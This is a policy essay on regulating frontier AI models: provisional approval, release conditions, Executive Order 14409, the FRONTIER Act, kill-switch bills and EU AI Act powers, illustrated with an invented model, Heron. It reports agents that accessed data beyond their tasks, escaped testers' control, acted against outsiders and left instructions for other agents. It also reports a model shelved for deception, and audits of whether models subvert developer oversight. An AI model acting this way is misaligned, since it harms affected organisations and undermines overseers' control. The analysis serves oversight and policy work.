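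The largest gap in the evidence concerns internal use. Mythos 5 took its shortcut to the state agency's data during a researcher's ordinary work, and Anthropic discovered this only through its own review. OpenAI's new assessors may be the first outsiders to provide detailed evidence from inside a company. thezvi lists the four claims that Apollo will examine: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' control, that strong tests do not provoke such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal any attempt. Apollo will publish two reports, which will include the questions it could not assess. According to Mother Jones, METR's work at OpenAI will be narrower than METR proposed in October.

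The claim about internal use will be the hardest to establish. Even if Apollo examines a million internal sessions and finds no attempt, the rate could still be three in a million, so a company whose agents run a billion sessions could have 3,000 undetected attempts. That calculation also assumes the last of the four claims, that Apollo would recognise an attempt in the records.

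## Provisional approval and conditions on release

Evidence with gaps this large often justifies neither unrestricted permission nor refusal, so a regulator can grant provisional approval, which limits the time, users or uses while the developer gathers more evidence. The invented model Heron first received provisional approval, and some of the conditions, such as the duty to report incidents, continued after the regulator lifted the limit on customers. Any permission can carry conditions like these, but a provisional one should also end if the developer doesn't provide the missing evidence.

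### The conditions a regulator can set

A condition is only useful if someone can check whether the developer is meeting it.

| What the condition covers | Example for Heron | How the regulator can check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may use the model | At most 500 business customers | Compare the customer list with billing records | Customers may share their access |
| What they may use it for | Security work only after an identity check | Read a sample of conversations | Attack and defence can look alike |
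| Which safeguards must run | The classifier that the auditor tested | Repeat the jailbreak tests | People invent new jailbreaks |
| Monitoring and reporting | Keep logs and report serious incidents within 72 hours | Inspect the logs without notice | Northlake cannot report what it fails to notice |
| How long the permission lasts | Three months | Check the date | Officials may keep extending it |

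Limits on the number of users are the easiest to verify, because developers bill their customers. But one customer may have 50,000 employees, or may build Heron into a product that anybody can use. The regulator should therefore count both the contracts and the people who can use the model.

Limits on uses are harder to enforce, because the same request can come from an attacker or from a company testing its own defences. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes how the company tries to distinguish them, starting with classifiers that check the model's output as it is generated. If the classifiers detect a possible violation in a high-risk case, they can pause the answer while a larger model reviews the conversation to determine whether the answer should be withheld. OpenAI may then review the account's other conversations, since a pattern of attacks may show up only across several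 of them. The company warned that these checks would sometimes delay or block legitimate work. A regulator should therefore ask how many legitimate requests the safeguards block as well as how many jailbreaks they miss, much as China's standard limits wrongful refusals.

A regulator can also relax one condition in return for another. A strict classifier might make Heron nearly useless to a security team that needs to write attack code to test its own network. The regulator could let Northlake apply a weaker classifier to vetted teams if it monitored them more closely.

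Vague wording makes a condition hard to enforce. When the Commerce Department lifted its controls on Fable 5, Anthropic reportedly agreed to "proactively detect and address security risks" (Center for AI Safety, *AISN #76*). It would be harder to show that Anthropic had broken that promise than to show that a developer had missed a 72-hour reporting deadline.

### Turning a provisional permission into a full one

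In April, Heron's regulator doubted whether the classifier would withstand new jailbreaks and whether Northlake would notice customers who kept trying. The auditor could test the classifier with 1,000 new attempts. If 10 succeeded, the true rate would very probably be below 2%, whereas the earlier result of 2 successes in 200 attempts was consistent with a rate as high as 3.6%. To test the monitoring, the auditor could misuse the model through 20 accounts without warning Northlake. Northlake would pass if it closed at least 18 of them within a day. The regulator should write the tests, the pass marks and the deadline into the permission at the start, before either side knows the results.

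A provisional permission should also state what happens if the deadline passes without a decision. If the permission continues, it is likely to become permanent. Northlake is already selling Heron, so further tests could lose it customers and would gain it little. Businesses build Heron into their own products, which makes withdrawal more expensive every month. Officials who withdraw it will be blamed for the disruption, while few people will notice if a test never takes place. The American system of accelerated drug approval has had similar trouble, with a third of the unfinished confirmatory trials past their original deadlines.

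If provisional approval expires automatically, the developer has a strong reason to finish the tests. But a slow regulator could shut down a safe product by failing to review the results in time. The law could allow one short extension, perhaps 30 days, for a developer that handed in its results on time.

Conditions on provisional permission are harder to enforce for frontier models than for drugs, because developers replace models so quickly. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public in July and planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. With a one-year provisional permission, a developer could leave every question unanswered, retire the model and apply for another provisional permission for its successor. The regulator could prevent this by refusing to approve the new model until the developer had answered the questions about the old one.

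### What Executive Order 14409 provides

The United States has a voluntary procedure that resembles the first stages of a provisional approval. It comes from section 3 of Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. The White House gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of models' hacking skill and a framework for reviewing the most skilled models.

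Under the order, a developer can ask the government whether a model in development counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides, after consulting other officials. The developer can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". Officials and the developer choose those partners together. Their early access is meant to promote "secure innovation" and strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure, which elsewhere in the order includes rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities.

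Under the order's text, the 30 days come before release to the partners, although some news reports, such as NDTV's *Trump Orders AI Developers To Share Models With Government Before Release*, describe them as coming before public release. If Northlake gave officials access to Heron on 1 March and used the full period, the partners could have it on 31 March. The order sets no date or test for public release. It also does not provide for a verdict at the end of the 30 days or require the developer to fix what officials find.

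Section 3 does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. That disclaimer covers only Section 3, and agencies keep their powers under other laws. The order also gives companies no rights they can enforce in court, so Northlake could not use it to sue if the review took 45 days. In principle, though, Northlake could release Heron without waiting for the review to finish.

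The voluntary design worries people who want stronger controls. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that major developers may decline to take part, that officials may define covered models too narrowly, and that the review may be too short to find the risks. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety group, welcomed the order but said the government must also have the power to block dangerous releases.

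An earlier draft, which Trump had planned to sign on 21 May, set a longer review period. He rejected it hours before the planned signing, reportedly after David Sacks, his former AI adviser, raised concerns. According to BGR, a lobbying firm, the draft allowed up to 90 days of government access, and some industry officials wanted 14 days. Gizmodo, which obtained a copy, found that review was voluntary under that draft too.

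A month is enough for many tests of what a model can do, including hacking exercises that last more than a day, because testers with enough computing power can run many at once. Ninety days might have been long enough to begin a deeper audit, but the order offers officials access to the model, not to the company's records.

### The unpublished framework

The agencies finished the framework by their 1 August deadline, after OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) points out that the benchmark and thresholds are classified, while the framework is unpublished but not classified.

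Most of what outsiders know about the framework comes from people who attended briefings. They told Mitchell that it limits which employees can use a model during the 30-day review and requires secure storage and detailed access logs. These precautions matter because, as the Congressional Research Service warns, a government collection of sensitive details about models could attract attackers. Officials from several agencies take part in the review, and no single office runs it.

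Officials also encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible. This is sensible because results from an early version may not apply to the finished product, but it leaves the developer less time to fix the problems reviewers find. A regulator could ask for an early version for the slow tests and then repeat a few of them on the final version.

The exclusion of open models is harder to defend. According to Mitchell, the framework expressly leaves them unrestricted after release too. An early review matters more for open models than for the closed ones the framework covers, because nobody can recall published weights.

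Secrecy also creates problems. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that it was unclear who could become a trusted partner and whether foreign governments would qualify. Semafor reported industry concern that companies left out of the briefings might not volunteer for a review they knew little about. In September, more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. According to Stan's *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026), they argued that secrecy helps the biggest developers because officials had mostly left smaller and open-source companies out of the briefings.

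The White House had not published it by mid-October. By then six companies had signed the White House accord on internal controls and audits. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), they also promised to monitor models during training and deployment and prevent them from hacking other systems. On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials, which is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities by the start of February. After meeting officials on 3 December, the companies committed to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA. These promises cover the companies' internal practices but don't specify what a particular model must achieve before its release.

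### GPT-5.6

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in stages before the framework existed. The White House's offices for cybersecurity and for science policy asked OpenAI to limit the launch to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its release.

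OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month. It thought it might have to stagger the release, but did not expect to need government approval for each customer, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). On 26 June it gave about 20 companies access to all three versions: Sol (the most powerful), Terra, and Luna (the cheapest).

OpenAI had already used more than 700,000 hours of chip time on an automated search for universal jailbreaks, which work across many requests. The company concluded that Sol did not cross the "Critical" threshold for hacking in its safety framework. Sol had found flaws in the Chromium and Firefox browsers but had not, on its own, turned them into a complete working attack. OpenAI acknowledged that such thresholds cannot capture every way people might use a model, and gave this uncertainty as one reason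 for a phased release. It wanted to learn from the preview whether the safeguards stopped misuse and still let honest customers do their work.

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, examined the model during the preview, while OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Mitchell that the administration had approved the release, which Axios reported on 8 July. A White House official disputed this, saying "No such permission is required or granted". Android Authority's *OpenAI's GPT‑5.6 models are here* (2026) dates the general release to 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

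Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI described its cooperation as voluntary. But the request came the same month the government forced Anthropic to take two models offline, so OpenAI had good reason to take it seriously.

The arrangement was incomplete as a provisional approval. It had a clear limit on users and a sensible purpose, but OpenAI promised a wider release only "in the coming weeks" and announced neither a date nor the standard the model had to meet. Without published criteria or CAISI's results, outsiders cannot tell whether the testing led to important fixes or only delayed the same product by two weeks. OpenAI said this kind of process should not become the long-term default, because it keeps useful tools from customers and from people defending computer systems.

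The preview was also unlikely to expose the behaviour the UK AI Security Institute saw in late July, when GPT-5.6 Sol acted against outsiders during a hacking exercise. Ordinary companies trying out a new model would rarely run hacking exercises on it with its classifiers off, so a regulator would need to order such tests separately.

### Restrictions that developers chose themselves

Anthropic had restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April without a comparable government request. The model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Anthropic shared it with selected partners through an early-access programme called Project Glasswing, and had still not released it to the public in early June.

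Anthropic limited Mythos Preview because of a danger it already knew about, whereas OpenAI's preview was partly meant to test how well its safeguards worked. Better safeguards might have made a wide release of Mythos Preview safer, and repairs to the vulnerable software would have, but more evidence of the model's skill would not. For such a model, a regulator should make wider access depend on those improvements, for example by waiting until the makers of the main operating systems had repaired the most serious flaws. The regulator would also need to set a final date, since software makers will never finish repairing everything.

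OpenAI made a stricter decision in September, when it shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, Reuters reported. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

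Offering GPT-6.1 Astra to only 20 companies would have been a poor alternative because it would have reduced exposure to the model without making it less deceptive. Provisional approval is appropriate when limited use can resolve doubts about a model. When tests have already found a serious fault, the regulator should refuse permission until the developer fixes it.

The decision is good evidence that a developer will sometimes give up a valuable release because of its own tests. Because developers can change their standards under pressure from rivals, it is weaker evidence that governments can leave such decisions to them. An authority would want to know how far GPT-6.1 Astra had missed the standard, whether GPT-6.2 Astra met the same one, and whether OpenAI still used the shelved model internally.

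### How much a staged release can reveal

The main advantage of a staged release is that mistakes affect fewer people. Suppose a fault in Heron would harm one customer in 1,000. If Northlake released Heron to a million customers at once, the fault would harm about 1,000 of them. In a preview with 500 customers, it would most likely harm nobody.

For the same reason, the preview might miss the fault. The chance that at least one of 500 customers would encounter it is 1 − 0.999<sup>500</sup>, or about 39%. Northlake would need about 3,000 customers to have a 95% chance of finding the fault, even if it noticed every case. The regulator could therefore widen access in steps, from 500 customers to 3,000 and then 30,000, checking the results before each increase.

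This calculation assumes that early customers resemble later ones, but officials and developers choose early customers because they trust them. Suppose one account in 10,000 among the general public belongs to someone planning a serious attack. A random sample of 500 accounts would have only a 5% chance of including an attacker, and the chance would probably be smaller for 500 vetted businesses. A preview without incidents is therefore weak evidence about misuse. It is better evidence about accidents and wrongly blocked requests, though large companies may have security staff who catch mistakes that a small firm would miss. Customers may also not report problems if they fear losing access.

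It would help to pay skilled people to attack the preview version, as OpenAI did when it had outside testers continue their work on GPT-5.6. The regulator could also add some ordinary customers, chosen by lottery, before full approval. Neither measure would show what millions of users will eventually try, so monitoring has to continue after full approval.

Early access also gives companies a commercial advantage. GPT-5.6's first customers had 13 days with a model that their competitors could not buy. Companies outside Project Glasswing could not use Mythos Preview to search their own software for flaws, even though attackers might find the same flaws by other means. Under the executive order, officials help choose the early users and so influence which companies get this advantage. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, quoted by Tom's Hardware, warned that officials could use this power against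 companies in conflict with the administration.

A regulator could reduce the advantage by publishing its criteria for early users and holding a lottery if too many companies qualified. For a model like Mythos Preview, it could restrict early users to finding and repairing flaws in systems they own or maintain. It could also set a fixed end date for early access to limit how long the chosen companies could stay ahead.

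## Suspending, revoking and restoring permission

The regulator in the Heron example first suspended the model's coding features, then revoked the whole permission because Northlake had hidden a jailbreak. A suspension leaves the permission in place, whereas revocation ends it, either as a penalty for misconduct or because nobody knows how to fix the danger. A safer model may be enough to restore permission after a safety problem, but a company that concealed an incident must also show that officials can trust its reports again.

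A recall goes further than a withdrawal because it covers copies people already have. The EU's AI Act defines withdrawing an AI system as stopping it from reaching anyone new, and recalling it as getting it back from its users or disabling it. Customers of a hosted model never hold a copy, so cutting off their access achieves both. But if Northlake had installed Heron on a bank's own servers, it would have to recall that copy.

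Developers can also withdraw models themselves. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it had made the model excessively flattering. A company can do this faster than any official can issue an order, without having to prove anything first, and can restore the model whenever it likes. A regulator could require developers to report withdrawals made for safety reasons and explain what they fixed before the model returns. It should not treat every such report as grounds for a formal suspension, or developers will hesitate to withdraw a model they have doubts about.

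### Triggers and graded responses

The table lists events that could lead a regulator to act against Heron, with a limited response to each and the circumstances that would justify taking the model offline completely.

| Trigger | Limited response | When to stop the model completely | What Northlake must show to return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious harm to outsiders | Disable the feature involved | Nobody knows the cause, or any use could repeat the harm | It has found the cause and its repair passes a test |
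| Loss of control | Stop Heron from working unattended or reaching outside systems | Northlake cannot tell what running copies are doing | It can detect and stop such behaviour |
| Failed safeguards | Tighten the classifier and limit each account | A widely known jailbreak exposes a dangerous skill | The safeguards meet the original pass mark |
| False statements | Have an auditor check Northlake's other claims | The permission depended on the false statement | An outsider has collected the evidence again |
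| Refused access | Fine Northlake daily and bar new customers | The refusal continues past a deadline | The inspection has finished |

Waiting for harm would often mean acting too late. Safeguard failures are a better early warning because an auditor can measure them. The regulator could write an automatic response into the permission. For example, the auditor could make 1,000 jailbreak attempts a month, and if more than 20 succeeded, Heron would return to its original limit of 500 customers. If the true success rate were 1%, chance alone would trigger the limit in fewer than one month in 500. If the rate rose to 3%, the test would trigger the limit in more than 95% of months. The auditor should run the test because Northlake would have an incentive to choose attempts that are easy to block.

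A developer that makes a false statement to the regulator or denies it access removes the regulator's grounds for believing that the model is safe, even though neither act proves that the model is dangerous. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits partly for this reason. If neither act were grounds for suspension, a developer with bad news would do better to hide it than to report it.

The regulator should normally choose the narrowest measure that contains the danger and widen it if the cause remains unclear. Narrow measures only work if the developer can carry them out. Switching off Heron's coding features requires software that recognises requests for code, and a jailbreak may get past that software too. The regulator would then have to restrict whole groups of customers or require the developer to return to an older version.

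### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

The most detailed American proposal for stopping a model is section 8 of the FRONTIER Act, introduced in the US House of Representatives in July. It would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill never requires a developer to get permission, so there would be no permission to revoke. For the same reason, lying to officials or denying an auditor access could bring fines under other sections but would not by itself justify an order to stop the model.

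The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". Read literally, this covers a risk that exists now even if the disaster could be years away. A court might still give "imminent" its ordinary meaning, on the view that Congress included the word for a reason. The drafters could settle the question by stating how soon the harm must be likely to occur.

The Secretary would have to put the finding in writing, with the facts and main reasons behind it. If the department had published methods for judging such risks, which Section 8 does not itself require, it would also have to apply them in a technical assessment. The Secretary would have to consult the department's new under secretary for AI security but could overrule that official.

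In an emergency, the Secretary could issue a provisional order on a preliminary determination, without a technical assessment. The developer would normally first get a warning and a chance to fix the problem and present its case. The Secretary could skip these steps if the danger was too urgent, but would have to explain why in writing and give the developer a chance to fix the problem promptly afterwards. The bill sets no minimum notice period.

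Any order would have to describe the danger, any repair that could remove it, the restrictions, the timetable for complying and the conditions for lifting the order. The developer would therefore know what it had to do to get its model back.

#### A dated example

Suppose the bill had become law unchanged and the Secretary took Heron offline without warning on 1 March.

| Date | What happens | Rule |
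|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Northlake receives the provisional order | The order takes effect immediately |
| 4 March | Congress has received a copy by now | The Secretary has 3 days to send it |
| 11 March | Northlake asks for a hearing | It has 10 days to apply |
| 10 April | The Secretary upholds the order after the hearing | The decision is due 30 days after the application |
| 14 April | The Secretary issues a final order | The provisional order would have lapsed on 15 April, after 45 days |
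| 15 April | Northlake sues | Ordinary court review is available only after a final order |
| 25 April | The court has set a timetable by now | It has 10 days to do so |
| 3 May | Northlake installs a new classifier and asks the Secretary to lift the order | It can apply at any time |
| 17 May | The Secretary answers | The answer is due within 14 days |
| 13 July | The final order lapses if it is still in force | It lasts 90 days unless the Secretary renews it |

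Northlake could not bring an ordinary lawsuit until Heron had been offline for 44 days, a long time for a product that its developer may replace within months. Before a final order, a court could hear only a claim that section 8 or the Secretary's authority under the Act violated the Constitution.

If the Secretary let the provisional order lapse on 15 April without issuing a final one, no court could ever rule on whether it had been lawful under the statute, even if the order was weak and had kept a model off the market for six weeks. The Secretary could not issue the same order again on the same facts, because a second provisional order about similar conduct would need materially different ones.

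Northlake might reach court sooner by giving up its hearing, because the Secretary could issue a final order on 12 March, once the 10 days to apply for one had passed. But the Secretary could also wait until mid-April, and Northlake would have lost the hearing at which the department had to show it all the information behind the order. The simplest remedy would be to let a court review a provisional order after about two weeks, with the order staying in force in the meantime, so the Secretary could still act first in an emergency.

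Only the federal district court in Washington, D.C., could hear the lawsuit. The court would have to move as fast as possible but would have no deadline for its judgment. The order would stay in force unless the court suspended it. The court could overturn the order if it was arbitrary or unlawful, but not merely because the judge would have weighed the risk differently. Northlake would have 30 days to appeal.

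#### Lifting and enforcing an order

The Secretary would have to lift an order, wholly or partly, once the developer had met its conditions or the model no longer presented an imminent catastrophic risk. Lifting an order in part could restore access to Heron in stages, first for security teams with verified identities and later for everyone. The Secretary bears the burden of proof at the hearing on the provisional order, but section 8 does not assign it when a developer later applies to have an order lifted. The Secretary and Northlake could therefore disagree about who had to show that Northlake's new classifier worked. After refusing one application, the Secretary could reject another without a full review unless the later application relied largely on new facts.

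Defying an order would cost up to $10 million a day. A company just above the bill's highest revenue threshold, $5 billion over three years, takes in about $4.6 million a day, so it would lose money by ignoring the order, though a much larger company might not. Anyone who wilfully broke an order could also face up to ten years in prison, which is probably a stronger deterrent for executives.

The public would see final orders, renewals and decisions to lift an order, with some redactions. The bill does not require the Secretary to publish provisional orders, although customers would notice if a popular model became unavailable. Section 8 would become the only way for federal officials, including the President, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, but an official who cited a different danger could argue that section 8 did not apply.

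#### The bill's prospects

The bill is still before the Energy and Commerce Committee of the US House of Representatives. Its lead sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, said in September that he hoped for a hearing in November and that a combined AI package could reach a floor vote in December (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). His co-author, Lori Trahan, has since been revising the bill, and on 19 November she released a summary of a new version that would let states keep laws stricter than the federal one (Broadband Breakfast, 2026, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*). The full text had not appeared by 29 November, so the time limits in section 8 could change. After the break-in at Hugging Face, another Democrat, Suhas Subramanyam, wants to add rules on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language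 to FRONTIER Act*).

The new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). Bills not passed by then lapse, and their sponsors have to introduce them again. Democrats will control both chambers, so Trahan's revision is probably a better guide to the next attempt than the July text.

### The rival American proposals

The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports that the Commerce Department would need an order from a judge of the federal district court in Washington, D.C., before suspending a model. The government would have to show an imminent threat of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from its developer's control. Outside evaluators would have 72 hours to report such a threat to the department.

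Anthropic's version would protect developers better than the FRONTIER Act would, and it need not be much slower. American judges can already issue temporary restraining orders within hours, without hearing the other side if the danger is urgent enough. But a judge with no technical staff would have to assess evidence, possibly including classified test results, about a model that few people understand. Whether Anthropic's version would work in an emergency depends largely on whether the judge could act on incomplete evidence and hold a full hearing later.

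The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July, would give this power to the Department of Homeland Security. It would also require developers to build and maintain the means to slow down, suspend or shut down their most powerful systems. The FRONTIER Act could penalise a developer for failing to stop a model, but section 8 does not require the developer to prepare for this. Without such preparation, an agent that runs many copies of itself across customers' computers might be hard to stop.

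According to PolicyRisk, a site that summarises legislation, the department could respond to a serious incident by ordering a developer to stop running a model, end access to it or suspend particular accounts. The developer would have to save the model's weights and activity records so that investigators could still study it afterwards. A company that objected could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours and would get an answer within five days, so it could have a decision about a week after the order, far sooner than under the FRONTIER Act. It could also go to court within 60 days. Defying an emergency order could cost up to $20 million a day.

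According to Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill*, the department could act when a deployed model causes catastrophic harm, and the bill covers only companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue from a qualifying model. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), a press release from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, presents the bill as a response to the Hugging Face break-in and to the concerns behind the June suspension of two Anthropic models. Neither case involved catastrophic harm, so if Tom's Hardware describes the bill correctly, the shutdown power would probably not have applied to either. The bill's duty to have a working shutdown system would have been more relevant to the break-in.

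Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz have been working with Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar on a bill about catastrophic risks. Semafor reported in September that the bill was thought to be the only one with a chance of passing before 2027, but the senators had not published its text. Cruz mentioned biological and nuclear threats, and a bill limited to those would leave out most of this year's incidents. Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to*, relaying a report by Punchbowl, attributes the bill's delay to disagreements with Anthropic, which objected to giving the Commerce Department an ongoing injunction power. This objection fits with Anthropic's own draft, which requires the department to persuade a judge. Anthropic also wanted the bill to require public disclosure of risks.

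| | Who decides | Main trigger | How the developer can object |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Commerce Secretary | Imminent catastrophic risk | At a departmental hearing, then in court after a final order |
| Anthropic's draft | Federal judge | Imminent threat of mass casualties or over $1 billion in damage | In court |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security Secretary | A serious incident | By asking for reconsideration, or in court |

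### The European Commission's powers

The European Commission can already take a general-purpose model off the EU market. It has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for such models since 2 August 2026. The Act gives it several steps to take before it restricts a model.

The Commission can demand documents and information from the developer, and may hold what the Act calls a structured dialogue first. If these do not settle whether the developer is complying, the Commission can evaluate the model. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, especially after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists. Before any evaluation, it must consult a board of national representatives. It can then appoint outside experts and demand access to the model, including its source code, through its programming interface or by other means.

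After that, the Commission can call on the developer to comply with its duties. It can also demand measures to reduce a risk if its evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk across the Union. Its strongest measure is to have the developer restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Act requires only that this measure be necessary and appropriate. The Commission may hold another dialogue first, and if the developer offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make that commitment binding and close the case.

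Under the Act, a developer that ignores one of these requests can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same limit applies to developers that give misleading information or refuse access for an evaluation. The Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and hear the developer's response before imposing a fine. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

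These powers cover more problems than section 8 does, because the Commission does not have to expect 50 deaths before it acts. They are less suited to an emergency, because the Act has no equivalent of a provisional order and no overall timetable. An evaluation followed by a dialogue could take months, and a jailbreak that spread online would probably do its damage before the Commission finished the evaluation.

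The first test may be the formal proceedings that Bloomberg expects against Anthropic and OpenAI over their escaped agents, possibly in December. Opening proceedings would start an investigation but not restrict either company's models.

The companies have a plausible defence, because the AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model reaches the market. That exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and the agents did reach real systems. But the testers had meant to keep them inside closed exercises, and an accident may not turn a laboratory test into a real-world one. The Commission has a stronger case where the model was already on sale in the EU, because the developer of a model with systemic risk must also assess and reduce risks from its development. The 2026 incidents involved both released and unreleased models, so the answer could differ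 between incidents.

### Whether the 2026 incidents would justify a suspension

A regulator with all five triggers would have had grounds to act on some of the incidents. Claude models caused small-scale harm by viewing, copying or deleting real organisations' data. The agents also escaped their testers' control for a time, since nobody knew what they were doing until days or months later.

The evidence of failed safeguards is weaker. The barriers around the tests failed, but the British testers worked with the developers' classifiers switched off, and Anthropic later found that the classifiers shipped with Fable 5 would have blocked its three main incidents. A regulator would therefore have had good reason to stop internet-connected tests, but much less reason to withdraw the commercial models.

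Anthropic's first explanation of its incidents was too confident, but the company corrected it within two months. If a regulator punished companies for false statements they had corrected, it would get fewer corrections. OpenAI did not let outside investigators query the main model behind the Hugging Face break-in. If its permission had required it to give them access, the regulator could have treated the refusal as a breach unless OpenAI had a good security reason.

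The incidents involved conduct that the FRONTIER Act lists, namely cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models that evade control, but they probably caused too little damage. The bill would not require the Secretary to wait for a catastrophe, however. When Mythos 5 published malicious software that real systems installed, the Secretary could perhaps have argued that $1 billion in damage was foreseeable, because such software can spread far beyond its first victims. The NotPetya attack of 2017 began with a tampered update to Ukrainian accounting software and caused about $10 billion in damage, according to a White House estimate.

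That argument would have been much weaker once the testers had disconnected the exercises from the internet. A provisional order might have been defensible for a few days, but a 90-day final order probably would not have been. The July bill offers a better response. After a critical safety incident, such as loss of control, the department could order an extra assessment of a very large developer by a licensed auditor, without having to show that a catastrophe is imminent.

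Anthropic's draft has nearly the same damage threshold as the FRONTIER Act, so the government would face the same difficulty before a judge. The Commission could investigate on much weaker evidence, unless the research exclusion bars the investigation.

None of these powers would have worked in the worst cases, because the incidents were discovered too late. Anthropic did not discover the January break-in until August, when an emergency order could no longer have protected the victim.

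### What withdrawal can undo

A developer that has prepared to switch off a hosted model can do so quickly, but the model's outputs remain. A customer who has received attack code still has it, and malicious software keeps spreading after the model that wrote it goes offline. Agents may also have created accounts or left instructions for other agents, as one did during the British tests. Investigators have to find and remove these separately.

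An order against a downloadable model can do much less. If 100,000 people had downloaded Heron's weights and one in 10,000 planned to misuse them, about ten people planning misuse would still have the model after the order. The order could stop Northlake from distributing more copies and releasing improved versions. Officials could also ask code-sharing sites to remove the files and cloud companies not to run them. This would help somewhat, because the largest open models need expensive chips that most people can only rent. It would do little against a well-funded group, or anyone with a smaller, compressed copy.

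An order also binds only those under the issuing government's jurisdiction. The US government could not easily enforce a recall against Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the open-weight Kimi K3. It could restrict American companies' use of the model, but people elsewhere would keep their copies.

A mistake in approving open weights lasts much longer than a mistake in approving a hosted model. Suppose testers discover a serious flaw after release. A developer might need a week to switch off a hosted model, but if people keep using downloaded copies for two years, the flaw stays exploitable about a hundred times as long. This is a good argument for releasing a model through a hosted service first and publishing its weights some months later if no serious problem appears. During those months, testers should also examine the model with its safeguards removed.

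The permanence of open weights makes a dangerous model hard to control, but regulators should also consider that it makes a safe model more reliable. A customer with its own copy keeps it even if the developer goes bankrupt, changes its terms or receives a bad order.

### Customers and fallback models

Switching off a hosted model can cause harm too. A hospital may use Heron to sort urgent messages, and a software company may have built it into a product with millions of users. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the shutdown power in the AI Kill Switch Act raises concerns about business continuity.

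A developer that becomes indispensable therefore gains some protection from officials. The regulator can reduce this problem by planning for a suspension when it grants permission. It could require Northlake to keep an older approved version ready and to let customers export their data. It could also require customers with critical uses to test a replacement every few months, because instructions that work well with Heron may fail with another model.

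The substitute must also be free of the problem that caused the suspension. A jailbreak that works on Heron may work on the previous version, especially if both share a classifier. A rival's model is less likely to have the same problem, but the rival may not have enough computing capacity to serve all of Northlake's customers at once. A regulator could ask large developers how much extra demand they could handle and give priority to hospitals and emergency services.

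The regulator could also give some customers more time to switch. If the danger is that outsiders misuse Heron to write attack code, the regulator could cut off the public immediately and give hospitals with verified staff another 72 hours. If the model itself is acting against its users, the extra time would leave the hospitals exposed, and they would do better with a simpler system that staff had already practised using. Orders under the FRONTIER Act could make such exceptions. According to PolicyRisk, the Kill Switch Act would require developers to notify affected users when practicable.

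### Licences that expire inside the chip

Some proposals would build the power to withdraw permission into the hardware. *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (2024), by Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND, a research institute, discusses offline licensing. A chip would need a digitally signed licence to work. Each licence would cover a limited amount of use, and the owner would have to get a new one before it ran out. The chip could check the signature itself, so it would not need a permanent internet connection.

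If the licences lasted 30 days, an authority that stopped renewing them could expect chips to keep working for about 15 more days on average, and 30 at most. Shorter licences would let the authority stop chips sooner but would make every owner depend more on its systems. A failed server or a lost signing key could shut down data centres whose owners had done nothing wrong, and an attacker who broke into the licensing office could do the same on purpose.

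A basic version would also disable the whole chip rather than only a particular model. To block only Heron, the chip would have to recognise Heron's weights, which a user could change slightly to avoid a match. Millions of existing chips lack such a mechanism, and foreign manufacturers might not add it. Offline licensing would therefore be more useful for controlling who can run very large data centres than for recalling a published model.

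A developer could use a similar idea for copies on customers' own servers. Northlake could encrypt Heron's weights so that they ran only on secure hardware with a key that expired every month. If the regulator revoked the permission, Northlake would stop issuing keys. A bank or hospital would have more control over its data than with a hosted service, and the regulator could still withdraw the model as long as nobody had extracted the unencrypted weights.

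## The suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026

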